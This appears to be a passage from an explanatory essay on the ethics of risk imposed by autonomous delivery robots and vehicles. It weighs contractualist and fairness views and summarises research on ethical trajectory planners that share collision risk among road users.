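The view can also reward ignorance. If the company's door records show that one cleaner accounts for most door openings, she has a strong objection to a fast robot. But if the strength of her objection depends on what the company knows, the company can weaken it by deleting the records, even though she is in just as much danger. Norcross's example of the governor suggests that deleting them shouldn't make a moral difference.

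A further objection is that everyone might improve their prospects by accepting a small chance of being chosen for a lethal medical experiment. Frick replies that each stage of a plan needs its own justification, and the person chosen can object to the experiment. By the same reasoning, everyone may have reason to accept a robot that passes an apparently empty doorway at speed, but once the robot detects someone in its path, it must brake for that person, however many people are waiting for parcels.

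John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, thinks the ex ante view fits many intuitions about whether to help the greatest number or those most at risk, but that it may be impossible to make it fit them all. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they live with. That would give the injured visitor a serious objection even though the risk to each visitor was tiny, but somebody would still have to decide how much that objection counts against the delay.

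### Sharing the benefits

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and that this right can be overridden only when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving can pass this test, since each driver accepts some danger from the others and is allowed to expose them to a similar danger.

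The corridor robot passes if all 500 workers use the door and receive parcels, but fails if the risk falls on ten of them or on visitors who gain nothing. The company could respond by slowing the robot down, rotating its route so that departments take turns bearing the risk, or paying each of the ten door users £10 a year, which would still leave the company £270 ahead. But £10 covers only the average harm, so a door user who ended up in hospital would have received £10 for an injury valued at £20,000, unless the company also promised to compensate anyone who got hurt.

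The result of Hansson's test depends heavily on how broadly the system is defined. A visitor may gain nothing from this robot but benefit from one that carries medicines in a hospital. Nearly any robot could pass if all robots count as one system, but few that work among the public would pass if each were judged separately.

American safety rules often require more precaution than a cost-benefit test would, which critics call irrational. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating defends these rules. He argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits because a serious injury interferes with so much of what a person might want to do. A parcel that arrives 2.7 s late interferes with almost nothing, so his argument supports slowing down at the door even when a cost-benefit test slightly favours speed. His argument is less helpful when speed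 itself prevents harm, as when the parcel contains blood for an operation.

### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned several of these ideas into software. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. Generate many possible paths for the car.
2. Estimate the risk that each path poses to every road user, which is the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do on a scale from 0 to 1.
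3. Set aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is left.
4. Choose the remaining path with the lowest combined cost of risk, delay and discomfort, and follow it for one time step.

The estimate of harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's velocity. If road users A and B have masses m and speeds v and meet at an angle α, the change for A is

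m(B)/(m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2v(A)v(B) cos α)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car moving at 10 m/s hits a cyclist from behind who is moving at 5 m/s and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s. A planner that minimised only its passengers' risk would therefore have little reason to keep clear of cyclists.

Four principles determine the cost of risk:

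- *Overall risk.* Reduce the average risk to all road users.
- *Equality.* Reduce the average difference between one person's risk and another's.
- *The worst-off.* Reduce the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, even if it is unlikely.
- *Responsibility.* Give somewhat less weight to the risk of people who create the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

The principles can conflict. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with oncoming traffic. The table shows invented risks for this case, in millionths. It adds the scores for overall risk and equality, weighted equally, and leaves out the other two principles.

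| Plan | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Pass wide | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Pass wide at a higher speed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Passing close has a lower average risk than passing wide, but the equality principle favors passing wide because passing close leaves the cyclist with most of the danger. Unfortunately, the principle also favors passing wide at a higher speed over passing wide at a lower one. The higher speed makes the risks more equal only by making two people less safe and nobody safer, which is of little value to the cyclist.

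Staying behind has by far the lowest risk, but it is slow. When the planner weighs risk against time, the car stays behind only if the designer counts the delay as less than about 4.7 on the same scale as the risk. A maximum acceptable risk of 5 for any one person would rule out every other plan, however the designer counts the delay. The car's ordinary speed therefore depends on both the risk limit and the value the designer gives to delay.

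Geisslinger and his co-authors tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving its principles equal weight. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other people's was lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated accidents, however, the harm to people outside the car was similar under both planners, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of accidents.

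Geisslinger and colleagues reported no travel times, so the trial doesn't show how much slower the fairer car was. They also left out the responsibility principle, the most contentious of the four, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. The principle is meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping out knowing that a driverless car will stop, but the researchers acknowledge that a planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life.

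They leave the weights and the maximum risk to social consensus, and suggest that countries or even individual users might want different settings. Himmelreich raises a similar possibility, that passengers late for a meeting might pay to override the safety settings. Individual settings are hard to reconcile with either Hansson or the contractualists, because they let the person who gains from speed decide how much danger a cyclist faces.

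### How much slower a fairer car is

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used reinforcement learning to train a planner with a limit on a penalty built from three of the same principles, all except responsibility. On 75 recorded traffic scenarios not used in training, its average risk score for other road users was 0.071 with the strictest limit, against 0.398 for a standard planner. The car's own risk also fell, from 0.082 to 0.029.

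A version that considered only the car's own risk scored 0.099 for other people. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering risk at all, and also considering other people added little compared with the variation between scenarios.

In one scenario, the car came up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic. The planner trained with the ethical cost stayed behind at a distance, while the others tried to overtake. If the cyclist rides at 5 m/s and the car could otherwise do 10 m/s, staying behind for 200 m adds 20 s. Such delays may be uncommon, since all the versions earned similar rewards during training, and those rewards included points for speed and progress. However, this comparison used the loosest of the three risk limits.

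Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measured progress more directly. They object that earlier planners, including Geisslinger's, estimate everyone's risk from the automated car's point of view. A driver may not see the car in her blind spot, so she can predict its next move much less well than it can predict hers. They also say that Geisslinger's planner ignores how much worse a collision would be for one side than the other. This seems unfair, since its harm formula gives the cyclist and the car very different values.

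Their own planner can minimise the car's risk, other people's risk or the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising the average instead of the car's risk alone raised the car's risk by 7% to 9% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22%. The average distance the car covered changed by less than 2% in every type of scenario, and in some cases it increased. The car merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, but otherwise waited for a wider one.

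When the car accounted only for other people's risk, it put itself in so much danger that total risk was higher than with either of the other settings. It was also slower than when risk was shared, covering up to 11% less distance at T-junctions.

These figures suggest that a car can treat other people much more fairly with almost no loss of ordinary performance. They don't show how much performance safety as a whole takes away, because even the selfish version was trying to avoid risk. The other cars also followed fixed paths and never reacted, and Tolksdorf and colleagues had to choose by hand how predictable the car was to each of them. A robot carrying a few kilograms of parcels past a blind doorway could injure a person's hip but has hardly any risk of its own to accept in return, so it can protect the person only by giving up time.
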